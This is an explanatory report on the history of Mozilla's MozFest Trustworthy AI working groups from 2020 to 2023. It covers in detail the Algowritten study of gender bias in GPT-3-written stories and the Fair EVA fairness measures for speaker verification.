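# The MozFest Trustworthy AI working groups, 2020 to 2023

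## How the working groups were set up and run

The MozFest Trustworthy AI working groups were volunteer communities that met online from 2020 to 2023 and built projects meant to make artificial intelligence more trustworthy. The Mozilla Foundation ran them as an extension of the Mozilla Festival (MozFest), its yearly gathering of technologists, activists, artists and educators. The foundation is the non-profit part of Mozilla, which began in 1998 as an open source software project. Mozilla's *Did you know that you can expand your MozFest experience* explains that the foundation owns the Mozilla Corporation, which does the commercial work.

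Each working group ran several projects at once. Each project had a lead, usually a volunteer, who proposed it, ran its calls and recruited contributors. The projects in one yearly round, from autumn to the spring festival, made up a cohort. There were three cohorts.

In a 2020 white paper, Mozilla defined trustworthy AI as AI that is "demonstrably worthy of trust", meaning technology that considers accountability, agency, and individual and collective well-being. It took the term from the European High Level Expert Group on AI. Mozilla focused mostly on consumer technology, such as social media, search engines, smart home devices and hiring platforms, and left police and military uses to other organisations. When it called for volunteers' projects in 2021, it described trustworthy AI more simply as AI that helps people rather than harming them, with human agency central to how companies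 build it and those companies truly accountable for it. The definition was wide enough to cover projects ranging from voice assistants to waste recycling.

Three related terms recur in the projects. Transparency means that outsiders can find out how a system works, what its makers trained it to do and what data they used. Data stewardship refers to the arrangements for who controls data, who may use it and who benefits from it. Algorithmic accountability means that those who make or use an algorithm must explain it, submit to judgement and face consequences.

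### The pilot of 2020–21

At the start of 2020, MozFest staff expected to move the festival to a new home and spread it over a longer period, according to Mozilla's *MozFest 2021* (2020). The pandemic pushed their work online. From 14 April to 7 May, two of them, Abigail Cabunoc Mayes and Chad Sansing, ran a series of open video calls called Movement-Building from Home. Mozilla's *New movement building home community calls* (2020) lists the four weekly themes as online meetings, community care, looking after oneself as an activist, and community management. More than 100 people took part. Drawing on the calls, Sansing advised in Mozilla's *It's a Wrap* keeping meetings under an hour, asking for no preparation, and giving more time to conversation among participants than to lectures.

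The calls built no projects, but both organisers went on to the working groups. Mozilla's *Foundation/Weekly Priorities/2020-06-08* (2020) already listed "Working Group planning" among the MozFest team's tasks. In July Cabunoc Mayes announced a pilot, the Building Trustworthy AI Working Group, for people who make AI products. Its goals were clear guidelines for trustworthy AI, a more diverse group of people involved in building AI, and new technologies that developers could use as building blocks. She was looking for one to three projects, and suggested a virtual hackathon, trials of industry checklists or new models of data governance. The team held a feedback workshop for industry on 20 August, and a second pilot, for civil society, was "in the works".

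By October the group had six projects, twice the upper end of what Cabunoc Mayes had sought. Mozilla named them and their leads:

- PRESC, a software tool for testing machine learning classifiers (programs that sort things into categories) on points that developers tend to overlook, such as bias. Muriel Rovira-Esteva, David Zeber and Martin Lopatka led it, all three from Mozilla itself.
- Nanny Surveillance State, Di Luong's study of how AI and surveillance affect nannies, housekeepers and other domestic workers.
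- The Narrative Future of AI, a series of workshops on bias in machine-written stories, under Marsha Courneya and David Jackson of Manchester Metropolitan University. Algowritten grew out of it.
- The Zen of AI, later the Zen of ML, a set of guiding principles for people who build AI products, under Wiebke Toussaint of Delft University of Technology.
- Truth as a Public Good, in which Tara Vassefi and a co-lead examined how to check that shared images and video are authentic, and who should decide the standards.
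- The Privacy Preserving Browser, Maddie Shang's plan for a web browser that would give people back control of their data.

The projects worked towards the festival of 8–19 March 2021, the first that Mozilla held entirely online. It drew 8,000 participants to 580 sessions, according to Mozilla's *What we do beyond our products*. On 13 March the working group held a hackathon open to festival-goers. Mozilla's *The Zen of ML* describes the projects' tasks. PRESC's leads wanted people to try the tool on their own data and models, contribute datasets or write code. Luong planned to involve domestic workers in the design of hiring platforms and produce a field guide for designers. The Zen team brought draft principles and hoped to leave with a version they could publish within weeks.

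Temi Popo, the Mozilla programme manager who led the group by then, gave a more modest account afterwards in Mozilla's *Building with a Bias for Inclusivity at MozFest 2021* (2021). PRESC had received comments on its code repository and general feedback on its methods, the Zen team's draft had been evaluated, and the Nanny project had held its workshop. Popo did not mention a field guide or new datasets.

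Each project had five to ten minutes in a demo session. The programme in Mozilla's *Trustworthy AI Hackathon* (2021) lists four of the six pilot projects and two that had joined for the hackathon: a map of AI organisations in the Middle East and North Africa, and a Dutch and Frisian voice data project. It does not list Truth as a Public Good or the browser. A member of Truth as a Public Good later credited MozFest with the project's existence, in feedback that Mozilla published from four of the six teams. The browser's team was not among the four.

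Mozilla reported "over 250 participants" in the pilot. In the same announcement, it put the membership of the builders' group at over 250. Joining that group required little more than signing up, so the participant figure does not mean that 250 people worked on the six projects.

### Two groups in 2021–22

For the second round, Mozilla added the civil society group that Cabunoc Mayes had promised. Mozilla defines AI builders as people who create AI products or technical standards, such as developers, data scientists and product managers. It defines civil society actors as people outside government and industry who work on AI's social effects through activism, art, journalism, research or teaching. In *Calling All Builders and Civil Society Actors*, Popo and Sansing wrote that they wanted to bring the two communities together to think critically about how AI tools affect society as well as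 to build better ones. The builders' group kept the pilot's goals almost unchanged. The civil society group was meant to increase the number of civil society actors who promote trustworthy AI, involve a wider range of people in designing, buying and regulating it, and help citizens hold companies to account.

Popo and Sansing, now co-chairs, planned to choose six projects for each group. Mozilla's wiki page *Working Groups*, last updated in May 2022, lists seven projects for one group and eight for the other.

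| Group | Project | What it set out to do |
|---|---|---|
| Builders | Fair EVA | Build a toolkit for testing whether voice assistants work equally well for all users |
| Builders | Visualizing Internet Subcultures on Social Media | Show interactively how online communities form and interact |
| Builders | Foundational Tech for Low-Resource Languages | Rethink the basic infrastructure for machine learning in South Asian languages that lack it |
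| Builders | Truth of Waste as a Public Good | Build an AI prototype to make waste recycling more transparent |
| Builders | MOSafely | Build technology that detects risks to young people online |
| Builders | Atlanta University Center Data Science Initiative | Develop a prototype tool for trustworthy AI |
| Builders | AI Unveiled | Make a game in which players discover how machine learning systems behave |
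| Civil society | A feminist dictionary in AI | Write a reference for designing gender-inclusive algorithms |
| Civil society | Accountability Case Labs | Develop case studies of AI accountability across professions |
| Civil society | AI Governance in Africa | Open a space for discussion and draft a white paper |
| Civil society | Audit of Delivery Platforms | Audit delivery services' algorithms in Ecuador in support of workers' rights |
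| Civil society | Black Communities – Data Cooperatives | Help Black communities gain more control over their data |
| Civil society | Harnessing the civic voice in AI impact assessment | Write guidance on involving affected communities in human rights assessments |
| Civil society | Trustworthy AI in Education Toolkit | Collect teaching materials for science educators |
| Civil society | Spelman College white paper | Centre Black women in the discussion of trustworthy AI |

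Part of the surplus came from the Atlanta and Spelman projects, which joined through Mozilla's HBCU Collaborative, a programme with historically Black colleges and universities. These American institutions were founded to educate Black students when most others excluded them. Not counting these two projects, the builders had the planned six and civil society had seven.

The feminist dictionary can serve to show the route through the round. Proposals were due by 30 July 2021. Popo and Sansing then weighed each one, in consultation with colleagues, on four criteria:

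- clarity: whether the proposal made plain what the lead hoped to achieve
- area of impact: whether the goal matched Mozilla's own priorities closely enough for Mozilla to find ways of supporting it
- feasibility: whether the lead had the time and resources to produce something in six months
- fit with MozFest: how the project would use the festival in its design, and what would follow afterwards.

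Half of these criteria concern fit with Mozilla and its festival. None required a lead to explain how they would know whether the finished project worked, although the question about what would follow the festival was closely related. Leads also had to propose an experimental project with a definite output, which could be an event, a product, a set of practices or a research paper.

Leads could expect an answer by mid-August. In September they could pitch their projects to members on a group call, and members then joined those that suited their skills and interests. Mozilla kept sign-up open through October. Mozilla's *Announcing the next round of the MozFest Trustworthy AI Working Groups* offered newcomers a choice of three roles. A contributor helped plan and carry out the work, an observer followed it and commented at milestones, and a potential user tried the results and reported faults.

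Over the following months, each lead attended monthly calls with the whole group, organised separate calls for the project team and had mentoring calls with the co-chairs. The results had to appear under an open licence such as CC BY 2.0, which lets anyone reuse a work if they credit its maker. At the festival, the dictionary had its own session on 7 March 2022 and a place at the Plug and Play, a joint demonstration and networking event, on 10 March. The project continued after its round, and Anastasia Karagianni had a session on it in the June 2023 festival programme.

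Mozilla's *Trustworthy AI Working Group Plug and Play* (2022) lists 13 projects, six from the builders and seven from civil society. The Spelman team had its own session. AI Unveiled is the only project missing from both the Plug and Play and the festival sessions that Mozilla advertised for the working groups. A place on the programme is evidence that a project still had someone to present it in March, but much weaker evidence that the promised toolkit or white paper existed by then. The organisers also intended the Plug and Play to recruit for the next cohort.

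Mozilla contributed mostly staff time and attention. It supplied the chairs and ran the calls, introduced leads to other experts, arranged mentoring by its employees and fellows, and gave the projects a place to present their work. Volunteers supplied the ideas, found their own teams and did the work. The call for projects did not list money among the support offered. The HBCU Collaborative was an exception, with backing that ordinary volunteer leads did not have. Mozilla funded the Spelman research team, led by Jaye Nias, which wrote a paper on Black women's experiences of what it called algorithmic microaggressions and presented its findings at MozFest 2022. The Atlanta students worked with Mozilla data scientists on a festival session about a "trustworthy AI scorecard" for data-powered products.

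### The Mozilla Technology Fund

Money could come from elsewhere in the foundation. On 7 October 2021, shortly after the second round began, Mozilla (2021) launched the Mozilla Technology Fund with $300,000 for awards of up to $50,000 each. The first awards were for open source projects on bias and transparency in AI, especially tools that would help watchdogs such as journalists and researchers examine influential systems. Mehan Jayasuriya, who worked on the fund, later explained in *2022 Funding Theme* that Mozilla chose this theme because its earlier grants and fellowships had given it a network of experts on these subjects who could advise the new projects.

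Mozilla made five awards for 2022, each with twelve months of expert support. Three went to projects about social media: the TikTok Observatory, which looked for political censorship on TikTok; MAKHNO, a tool for monitoring what platforms take down; and TheirTube, which shows how YouTube's recommendations differ for different types of viewers. The other two went to Algowritten, from the first working group cohort, and Fair EVA, from the second.

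Mozilla presented the pair as alumni of the working groups, and two out of five is a high share for a small volunteer programme. It is less clear how the groups contributed to this. The same foundation ran both programmes with similar aims, so a project that suited one was likely to suit the other. Fair EVA had also joined its cohort only weeks before the fund opened. But its lead, Wiebke Toussaint, whom Mozilla's *2022 Bias and Transparency in AI* names as the awardee, had already led the Zen of AI in the working groups' pilot.

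The fund continued with a different theme, and Mozilla's *Auditing AI* (2023) announced eight more projects, all on tools for auditing AI systems. According to *What We Fund*, Mozilla later paused new grantmaking programmes while it worked out a strategy.

### Who joined, and how

The only research paper to describe the groups' membership, *Towards Openness Beyond Open Access*, came out in January 2023. Ding, Akiki and colleagues (2023) compared the builders' group with two other open communities in AI. One was the BigScience Workshop, in which more than 1,000 volunteer researchers trained a multilingual language model, BLOOM, between May 2021 and July 2022. The other was The Turing Way, a handbook of good practice in data science with more than 400 volunteer co-writers. Ding, Akiki and colleagues read the communities' public materials and interviewed an unreported number of community leaders.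 They used this material to map how a typical member discovers a community, joins, contributes and comes to lead.

People found the working group through Mozilla's name and existing communities, chiefly the festival community and Mozilla's network of developers. The organisers also invited local partners in cities where the festival took place. Anyone could join through a mailing list, a Slack channel or a video call, without the degrees and interviews that AI laboratories require. Many people only watched after joining, which the leaders Ding and colleagues interviewed considered normal and useful because it lets people look around safely before they commit.

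Contributing depended more on timing than it did in The Turing Way, where a newcomer can add to the handbook in any month. The working group's projects had a fixed deadline in spring, and the openings for new people changed as a project advanced. Across the three communities, members wanted to work on problems they had no room for in their jobs, gain skills, and produce a paper, tool or talk. Some became leaders because an existing leader invited them, and others because they had worked on something for so long that everybody treated it as theirs. Any member could also propose a project and recruit people to it. A title such as "AI Builder" gave some recognition to those who did not think of themselves as technical.

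This account is plausible, but it comes from insiders. Popo, the group's chair, is a co-author. Three of the other four co-authors, Jennifer Ding, Christopher Akiki and Anne Lee Steele, were on the speaker list for the group's demo day two months later, and Steele was The Turing Way's community manager. The method also does not include people who joined and then left, or who applied unsuccessfully.

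Ding and colleagues also report that the working group had over 400 members, up from 250 in the pilot, and that over 20 projects had "graduated". Mozilla lists six projects in the first cohort and 15 in the second, 21 in total, and the third cohort had not yet finished. Unless Ding and colleagues counted other projects, all 21 must have graduated, including the browser and AI Unveiled. "Graduated" therefore probably means that a project had been through a round, whatever it produced.

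### The last round and the end of the groups

The third round was smaller. Mozilla's *Trustworthy AI Working Groups* invited proposals only for the builders' group, with a deadline of 30 June 2022. Three projects took part. The Kwanele App Pilot, from Leonora Tima's South African organisation, was to help women and children report gender-based violence and keep what they need for a court case. Bountiful Futures planned a library of visual tools to let non-programmers inspect AI models for bias and give feedback. The third project was a system for filtering unwanted content out of social media data.

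Mozilla also invited four teams to build virtual worlds in Mozilla Hubs, its platform for 3D online rooms. The worlds were an "AI-musement Park", a world tour of public engagement with AI by the youth network AI Future Lab, an exhibit on how reproductive rights appear online, and a game jam (a short game-making event) on misinformation. Meetings were to run from September 2022 to April 2023.

The cohort's demo day was part of the online festival of March 2023 and almost certainly took place. Mozilla's *MozFest Trustworthy AI Working Group Demo Day 2023* (2023) links to a recording. Mozilla's *Schedule changes* (2023) lists the demo day among sessions cancelled on 27 July 2023, but the festival was over by then, and the same entry lists nearly the whole programme as cancelled, including the opening and closing ceremonies. Somebody seems to have been clearing out an old schedule. Mozilla's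 *AI Transparency in Practice demystified! Ask us Anything!* (2023), the page of another session in that entry, also links to a recording. Kwanele, Bountiful Futures and AI Future Lab were on the demo day's programme, but the content filter was not.

Mozilla probably did cancel one session, the one for the virtual worlds. On 9 June it added that session and another for working group demos to the in-person festival in Amsterdam later that month. It withdrew the virtual worlds session on 14 June, before the event. The demos stayed on the schedule and are the last known activity of the working groups.

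The groups ended around the middle of 2023, but the exact date and the reason are unknown. No public statement from Mozilla about closing them has been found, nor has a call for a fourth cohort. Mozilla was starting other activities for the same audience. In March 2023 it relaunched Mozilla Builders with a one-day, in-person Responsible AI Challenge, according to its *Meet the 'Responsible AI Challenge' top 10 finalists*, but no known source describes this as a replacement for the groups. Mozilla's *MozFest Virtual Gatherings*, an undated invitation, offers monthly online events between festivals. These kept up the year-round contact, but focused on exchanging views and sharing research and art rather than on six months of work towards a deliverable.

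MozFest continues, and the 2026 edition was due in Barcelona on 28–30 October. *Mozilla Festival 2026*, an outline published by the Association for Progressive Communications, an international network of digital rights organisations, lists debates, labs, showcases and talks. One track is for developers of open source AI and another is for start-up founders, some of them working on trustworthy AI. The outline mentions no volunteer groups that meet and build between festivals.

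## Algowritten: reading machine-written stories for bias

Algowritten was a project about bias in fiction that people write with AI. David Jackson and Marsha Courneya started it in the first cohort as The Narrative Future of AI. It produced a collection of short stories with readers' comments and, later, Stepford, a prototype program that points out sexism in a text.

According to *Unreliable Narrator* (Jackson and Courneya, 2023), the fullest account of the project, the group first discussed building an application but decided instead to write stories with GPT-2 and GPT-3, two OpenAI language models, and look for bias in the results. A language model continues an opening text, called a prompt, by adding one likely word after another, following patterns in the enormous body of writing used to train it. Jackson and Courneya feared that such a model would keep pulling stories back towards the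 plots and characters most common in that writing, at the expense of marginalised storytellers.

### Writing and annotating the stories

Volunteers, including the two leads, wrote the stories together with the models. Courneya and Jackson (2021) told festival-goers in *The Narrative Future of AI* that the group used GPT-3 through AI Dungeon. In this text game, the player types a line and the model continues the adventure. The group set science fiction as a loose boundary, and the collection also includes horror, fantasy and literary fiction.

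Reading groups then met online every two weeks to discuss the stories and commented in the margins of shared documents. Toby Heys, a professor who worked on the project with Jackson and Courneya, assembled artists and scientists to review the texts. For MozFest in March 2021, the leads put the collection on a website where visitors could add comments, and held group discussions during the festival. They also wrote an introduction that summarized the reading groups' main points.

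The readers found sexism most often, along with racist patterns and heteronormative ones, which treat heterosexuality as the norm. *Algowritten*, an undated Mozilla Foundation profile, gives the team's examples: stories in which only men could be engineers, romances with men defined the women, or women took the blame for men's bad behaviour. Jackson and Courneya do not report how many stories, readers or comments there were, so their account does not show how common each pattern was.

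Mozilla's *Narrative Future of AI*, a wiki page from the pilot, said the analysis would also be the basis for a first set of recommendations for writers who use such tools. The 2023 article mentions the introduction but no recommendations.

### "Love and Rockets" and "Undercroft AI"

For "Love and Rockets", Jackson gave the model the opening paragraphs of a chapter from *Babel-17*, a 1960s space novel by the queer writer Samuel R. Delany. The novel has a range of queer characters and relationships. The model soon wrote Delany into the story as a character, perhaps because Jackson had credited the source, and then made him the lover of the queer female protagonist. One reader remarked that as soon as a man and a woman share a scene, "they have to be in love". Courneya later called this tendency a "course correction toward heteronormativity".

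The model wrote most of Courneya's horror thriller "Undercroft AI". A murderous man physically threatens the heroine, and readers marked the sexual and heteronormative details as sexist. But a man hunting a woman is one of the oldest plots in horror, and a model continuing a horror story is, in a sense, supposed to follow the genre's conventions. Courneya reflected that it was hard to separate sexism in the model from the sexism of the fiction it was imitating.

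This is a confound, because the method could not separate the two possible causes. The readers could say that a passage was sexist, and they may well have been right. But they could not say that the model had added the sexism, because they did not know how human writers would continue the same opening, or how often the model would have continued it differently on another attempt. A volunteer also supplied at least the prompt for each story, and the readers knew that they were looking for bias.

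"Love and Rockets" is better evidence than "Undercroft AI" because the model returned to the convention even though the story's opening pointed away from it. Jackson and Courneya also found it more revealing. But it is only one story, and heterosexual romance was standard in 1960s space fiction, so the genre could explain the result. The readers wondered whether the model would have inferred a same-sex romance from two characters of the same sex. That would have been easy to test repeatedly, but the article reports no such test. The leads continued to examine genre, and Mozilla Foundation's *Experience Building Trustworthy AI at MozFest* lists their session at the 2022 festival as "Genre Bias in AI-generated text".

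### Counting instead of reading

Three months after the 2021 festival, Li Lucy and David Bamman of the University of California, Berkeley published *Gender and Representation Bias in GPT-3 Generated Stories* (2021), which made the kind of comparison that the reading groups lacked. They took 2,154 main characters from 402 contemporary English-language novels and, for each one, picked ten sentences that named the character without using "he" or "she". They gave each sentence to GPT-3 as a prompt five times, producing about 107,700 stories. As a control, they used the passages that follow the same sentences in the novels.

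They then classed each main character as feminine or masculine, mostly by the pronouns in the story, and compared the two sets. A topic model, a program that groups words that tend to occur together, sorted the vocabulary into 50 topics. Family took up 1.4 percentage points more of the stories about feminine characters, and war 0.8 points less. These differences are sizable given that the average share of a topic is only 2%. Words describing feminine characters were closer to a list of words for physical appearance, and words describing masculine characters were closer to a list for power.

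Different openings might explain such gaps, so Lucy and Bamman also looked at 7,334 paired stories. In each pair, GPT-3 had continued the same sentence once with a "she" and once with a "he". The gaps narrowed to 0.7 points for family and 0.6 for war, and the differences in appearance and power persisted. This is strong evidence that GPT-3 linked gender with particular kinds of story, but it does not show which came first. GPT-3 chose the pronouns itself, so it may have been more likely to use "he" when a story was already turning to war.

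The control is relevant to the problem with "Undercroft AI". Across topics, the gender differences in GPT-3's stories closely followed those in the novels, with a correlation of 0.84 (1 would be a perfect match). On average, GPT-3 was mostly reproducing the patterns of published fiction. It also tended to return to those patterns when a prompt suggested something else. If the opening sentence was about politics, the story was more likely to stay with politics when the main character was masculine. Giving a character a powerful verb in the opening sentence did little to raise the power scores, and characters who were not masculine still scored below the masculine average even with such verbs. Lucy and Bamman thus measured something like Courneya's "course correction" for gender roles. They did not measure whom the characters fell in love with.

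That omission is typical of what counting words misses. A word list can flag a woman described as "beautiful", but it can't detect a plot that blames her for a man's violence or turns a queer author into a heterosexual love interest. The readers noticed such things at once, but they could not supply a rate or a baseline, so a striking story might have been a chance result.

Later research suggests that word counts can be a poor measure even of what they are meant to capture. *Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026) compared word counts with three people's judgements of 50 pairs of machine-written bedtime stories. The two agreed fairly well on communion, meaning warmth and care for others (a correlation of 0.67), but much less on agency, meaning initiative and assertiveness (0.25), and hardly at all on ability (0.04). The judges agreed well with one another, so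 careless reading is unlikely to explain the weak correlations.

### Stories by newer models

GPT-3 dates from 2020 and its particular faults are out of date, but some of the patterns persist in later models. The 50 pairs came from a much larger experiment in which Muthukumarana and colleagues collected 62,873 bedtime stories from 16 models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Llama. The requests differed in the storyteller, the family's country of origin and whether the child was a daughter or a son. With the other details held constant, stories for sons had 8.5% more agency words and 6.7% fewer communion words than stories for daughters. Nearly every story contained both kinds, so the difference is one of emphasis. The low correlation for agency is also a reason not to infer much from this difference about the heroes' actions.

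Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, made the comparison with human writers that "Undercroft AI" lacked. They gave six models the start of a story about a talking animal of unstated gender, such as a bear who must go to the river, and collected 23,800 continuations. The animal was masculine in 40.6% of them and feminine in 2.2%. In the rest, the models used "it" or "they", or repeated a noun such as "the bear". In an earlier survey, 1,327 people had completed almost the same story, and 39.9% of them made the animal masculine and 13.4% feminine. The respondents were volunteers recruited through a data journalism outlet, so they do not represent writers in general. Even so, the models made the animal masculine about as often as people did but feminine only a sixth as often, which the conventions of animal stories alone cannot explain.

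Models can also overrepresent female characters. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) reports that ten recent models typically made 65% to more than 80% of the characters female in stories about people in 106 occupations. One explanation, which fits what Finkley and colleagues suspect, is that developers have corrected their models for stories about doctors and flight attendants but not for stories about bears. If so, a model can pass the familiar tests of gender bias and still be biased in stories those tests don't cover.

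*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) partly answers the question that "Love and Rockets" left open. It describes stories about a nurse and the nurse's partner. When the prompt's wording made the nurse a man, most continuations gave him a female partner, and a minority became same-sex romances.

### Stepford

In 2022, Jackson, Courneya and their arts organisation, Naromass, used their award from the Mozilla Technology Fund to build Stepford, a follow-up project that returned to the idea of an application. When it announced the awards, Mozilla had described a service where people could sign up, submit a text and get an analysis of how it might be sexist.

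Stepford is largely a long prompt for GPT-3 that briefly describes sexist language and gives some examples of how to respond to it. GPT-3 then receives a passage of fiction, picks out a line as sexist and explains why. Mozilla Foundation's profile describes this as training GPT-3, but Jackson and Courneya describe only a prompt, which does not change the model. The screen shows the passage on the left and the verdict on the right, above a scale on which readers mark how much they agree.

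The team made the verdicts judgemental on purpose. Stepford might respond, "Wow! The man in this story is treating women like objects," instead of reporting that a paragraph is biased. In the Mozilla Foundation's profile, Courneya explains that people discuss more when the AI has a somewhat human character.

Eight people tried the Stepford prototype in a closed test. They worked in pairs of their own choosing and rated its verdicts on passages by both human writers and AI. They disagreed with many of the verdicts, both the lines it chose and the reasons it gave. These disagreements led to long discussions of gender bias in mainstream fiction. Where one member of a pair was more sensitive to sexist language than the other, both examined their own biases. Many felt particularly accountable for their ratings because they were judging the opinions of what seemed to be another mind.

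At a demonstration before the test, during a University of Michigan workshop in September 2022, some people objected that the same word can be an insult or a reclaimed term, depending on who uses it. Women musicians have reclaimed "bitch", for example, and a program that flags the word without accounting for who wrote it could censor the people it is supposed to protect. Many of the eight testers worried about censorship more broadly, fearing that automatic detection would get authors "cancelled", clean up the ugliness of the past or make writers afraid to be spontaneous.

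Jackson and Courneya also concede that, to write the examples for Stepford, they had to treat sexism as something a line either has or lacks, and to assume a male, heterosexual point of view behind the sexist examples. Their article argues that whether a line is sexist depends on who is speaking, to whom and in what setting.

They reply that Stepford should be judged as a way to start a conversation, not by how well it detects sexism. They connect this to "algorithmic reparation", the idea that people should use computational tools to intervene on behalf of marginalised groups rather than to pursue neutrality. A later experiment by Finkley and colleagues gives their distrust of neutrality some support, because the models often avoided gender altogether and female animals were still nearly absent.

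The reply fits what happened in the test, where a wrong verdict was apparently as good a starting point as a right one. But by that standard the tool could hardly fail, because eight people asked to discuss sexism in fiction will probably have a good discussion anyway, and there was no group without Stepford to compare them with. The reply also doesn't cover the other uses the team had in mind. Jackson told Mozilla that the project could lead to something like the writing assistant Grammarly, but for sexism, and the team hoped to feed its methods back into language models. Both uses depend on the verdicts being right. Jayasuriya's summary of the fund's first year credits the project with "a mechanism for evaluating sexism in GPT-3 generated text". That is accurate if it means that the mechanism exists, but Jackson and Courneya published no ratings showing how well it worked.

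A stronger model might not solve this. Muthukumarana and colleagues asked a 2026 OpenAI model to compare the emphasis of two bedtime stories in each of 50 pairs that their human readers had also judged. Its agreement with the readers was between 0.18 and 0.36, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This task requires some of the same judgement as finding a sexist line, though the two are different.

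Neither the collection nor Stepford appears to be maintained. Mozilla's wiki page names Jackson and Courneya as maintainers of Algowritten, but the page's text dates from before September 2021. Their 2023 article is the latest dated publication on the project, and it still treats Stepford as a prototype. The collection's full title begins with *Algowritten I*, but no second volume is known.

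## Fair EVA: measuring whether voice identification works equally well for everyone

Fair EVA was a project to test whether technology that recognises people by their voice works equally well for everyone. Wiebke Toussaint Hutiri, an engineer and computer scientist then doing a doctorate at Delft University of Technology, brought it into the second working group cohort. Her early papers are under the name Toussaint. Mozilla had listed the project as a toolkit for voice assistants in general, but the software the team later released covers only speaker verification, which uses a person's voice to check that they are who they say they are.

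Hutiri's project in the first cohort, the Zen of ML, was a set of principles for people learning to build machine learning systems. It was modeled on the Zen of Python, 19 aphorisms for Python programmers, such as "Readability counts." The team argued on the project's website that free tools now let anybody use machine learning without noticing how its outputs can go wrong. A list that people saw in their first lessons might shape their habits, even though nobody could enforce it.

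The team wanted 18 to 20 short sentences with little jargon. According to MozFest's *The Zen of Machine Learning (ML)* (2021), the team had 15 to 20 draft statements ready for the March 2021 hackathon. In November 2025, The Zen of ML's *Get involved* still described the launch of version 0.1 as in the future. The project produced drafts and a clear idea of what good principles would look like, but no finished list is known.

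Fair EVA was for much the same audience, developers who are not specialists in fairness, but it gave them something to calculate.

### How speaker verification works

People often confuse speaker verification with speech recognition, which turns spoken words into text. Mozilla Foundation's profile of Fair EVA gives examples of how speaker verification is used. Customers of the Kenyan mobile money service M-Pesa can say a fixed phrase as a password. Some call centres can verify a caller from only about 20 seconds of ordinary conversation, so the caller may not notice the check. In Mexico, the bank BBVA lets pensioners prove by voice that they are still alive and entitled to their pension.

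A check has four steps:

1. Enrolment: the genuine speaker provides a recording, and a neural network turns it into a list of numbers that represents the voice.
2. Trial: somebody claims to be that speaker, and the network turns their speech into a second list.
3. Similarity score: a program compares the two lists and gives a higher score the more alike they are.
4. Threshold: if the score is above a value that the developers have set, the system accepts the speaker. Otherwise it rejects them.

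Two recordings of one person usually score higher than recordings of two different people, but the ranges overlap, so every threshold leads to some errors. The system can accept the wrong person (a false acceptance, or false positive) or reject the right one (a false rejection, or false negative). Raising the threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections.

A false acceptance might give a thief access to a bank account, and a false rejection might force a pensioner to travel to a distant office. Hutiri told Hendrix (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Your Voice*, that she knew of no case like the pensioner's. She thought people might not yet notice such failures because so few know the technology is in use.

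### The fairness measures

Toussaint and Ding (2021), in *SVEva Fair*, proposed a way to compare these errors across groups. Aaron Yi Ding was Hutiri's co-author at Delft, and SVEva stands for Speaker Verification Evaluation. They started from the detection cost, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology recommends for evaluating speaker verification. With the settings they used, it is:

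C = 0.05 × false negative rate + 0.95 × false positive rate

The weights come from assuming that one trial in 20 is by the genuine speaker and that the two errors are equally serious. A bank or a pension office could reasonably choose different weights.

Toussaint and Ding find the threshold that minimizes the cost for all test speakers together, then divide each subgroup's cost at that threshold by the overall cost. A ratio above 1 means that the system works worse for the subgroup than on average. To compare whole models, they add up the amounts by which the ratios exceed 1 and call the total the fairness index. Subgroups with a ratio below 1 add nothing to the total, so the best possible index is 0.

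The paper illustrates the two error rates with 10.36% false negatives and 0.27% false positives. These give a detection cost of 0.05 × 0.1036 + 0.95 × 0.0027, or 0.0077. An invented subgroup with 15% false negatives and 0.5% false positives at the same threshold would have a detection cost of 0.05 × 0.15 + 0.95 × 0.005, or 0.0123. That is about 1.6 times the first figure, so this subgroup would add about 0.6 to the fairness index.

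The index is a rough measure. It gives a subgroup of five people the same weight as one of 400, and a model that worked equally badly for everybody would get a perfect 0. Toussaint and Ding point out that no particular value marks a model as fair enough. They also seem to have miscalculated the index for two models. The values they print, 16.06 and 16.14, are the sums of the ratios above 1, but their formula requires subtracting 1 from each ratio first, which gives 6.06 and 6.14. Their conclusion that the two models are about equally fair by this measure still holds, because each has ten subgroups with ratios above 1, so both values fall by 10.

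### Which groups the models served worse

Hutiri and Ding (2022) presented the main study, *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition*, at FAccT, a leading conference on fairness in computing. They examined two public models that serve as baselines for the popular VoxCeleb Speaker Recognition Challenge. The models' training data contained nearly a million clips of 5,994 speakers, 61% of them male. Americans were the largest nationality, at 29%.

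Hutiri and Ding tested the models on a separate collection of YouTube recordings of 1,251 celebrities. Their main results come from a harder test on 1,190 of the celebrities, which pairs different speakers only if they have the same gender and nationality. This is more realistic than pairing people at random, since somebody who tries to use another person's phone or smart speaker is often a relative or colleague.

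The table shows the cost ratios for the larger and more accurate model, with the number of speakers in brackets. It leaves out four nationalities that had only one gender in the test, each with five or six speakers.

| Nationality | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.92 (368) | 0.84 (431) |
| United Kingdom | 1.46 (88) | 0.95 (127) |
| Canada | 1.45 (25) | 0.73 (29) |
| Australia | 1.15 (12) | 0.90 (25) |
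| India | 2.58 (11) | 1.22 (15) |
| Norway | 1.47 (7) | 2.57 (13) |
| Ireland | 0.71 (5) | 1.04 (13) |

In all five nationalities with at least ten speakers of each gender, the model worked worse for women than for men. For Canadians and Indians, the detection cost for women was about twice that for men. The model worked worse for men among Norwegian and Irish speakers, but those groups included only seven and five women, respectively. Hutiri and Ding write that American women were the only female group with a ratio below 1, but Irish women also had a ratio below 1 in their results.

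The gender gap is probably not unique to these recordings. Hutiri and Ding mention a 2013 competition for speaker recognition on mobile devices, in which all 12 systems did worse on women, with an average error rate 49% higher than for men. The explanation at the time was that the training data had two men for every woman.

The evidence on nationality is weaker. Americans made up 67% of the speakers in the harder test, so they largely determined both the overall average and the threshold, and their ratios were bound to be fairly close to 1. The ratios for other nationalities partly measure how far their scores differ from those of Americans.

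The false positive rate for Indian women was probably 13 times the rate for American men, rather than 13 times the average, as Hutiri and Ding report. They put American men at exactly 1.00 for both error rates but at 0.84 for cost, and these figures can't all be relative to the same average. If the paper's illustrative error rates are the model's overall rates, as the matching cost of 0.0077 suggests, the false positive rate for Indian women was about five times the average. That would still be a serious weakness in a security check, though the estimate is based on 11 women.

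The cost ratio can also hide differences in the separate error rates. The false positive rate for British men was 3.5 times that for American men, while their false negative rate was 30% lower. These differences nearly cancel out in the cost, giving British men a ratio of 0.95, which looks slightly better than average. A bank worried about fraud would want to know about the higher false positive rate.

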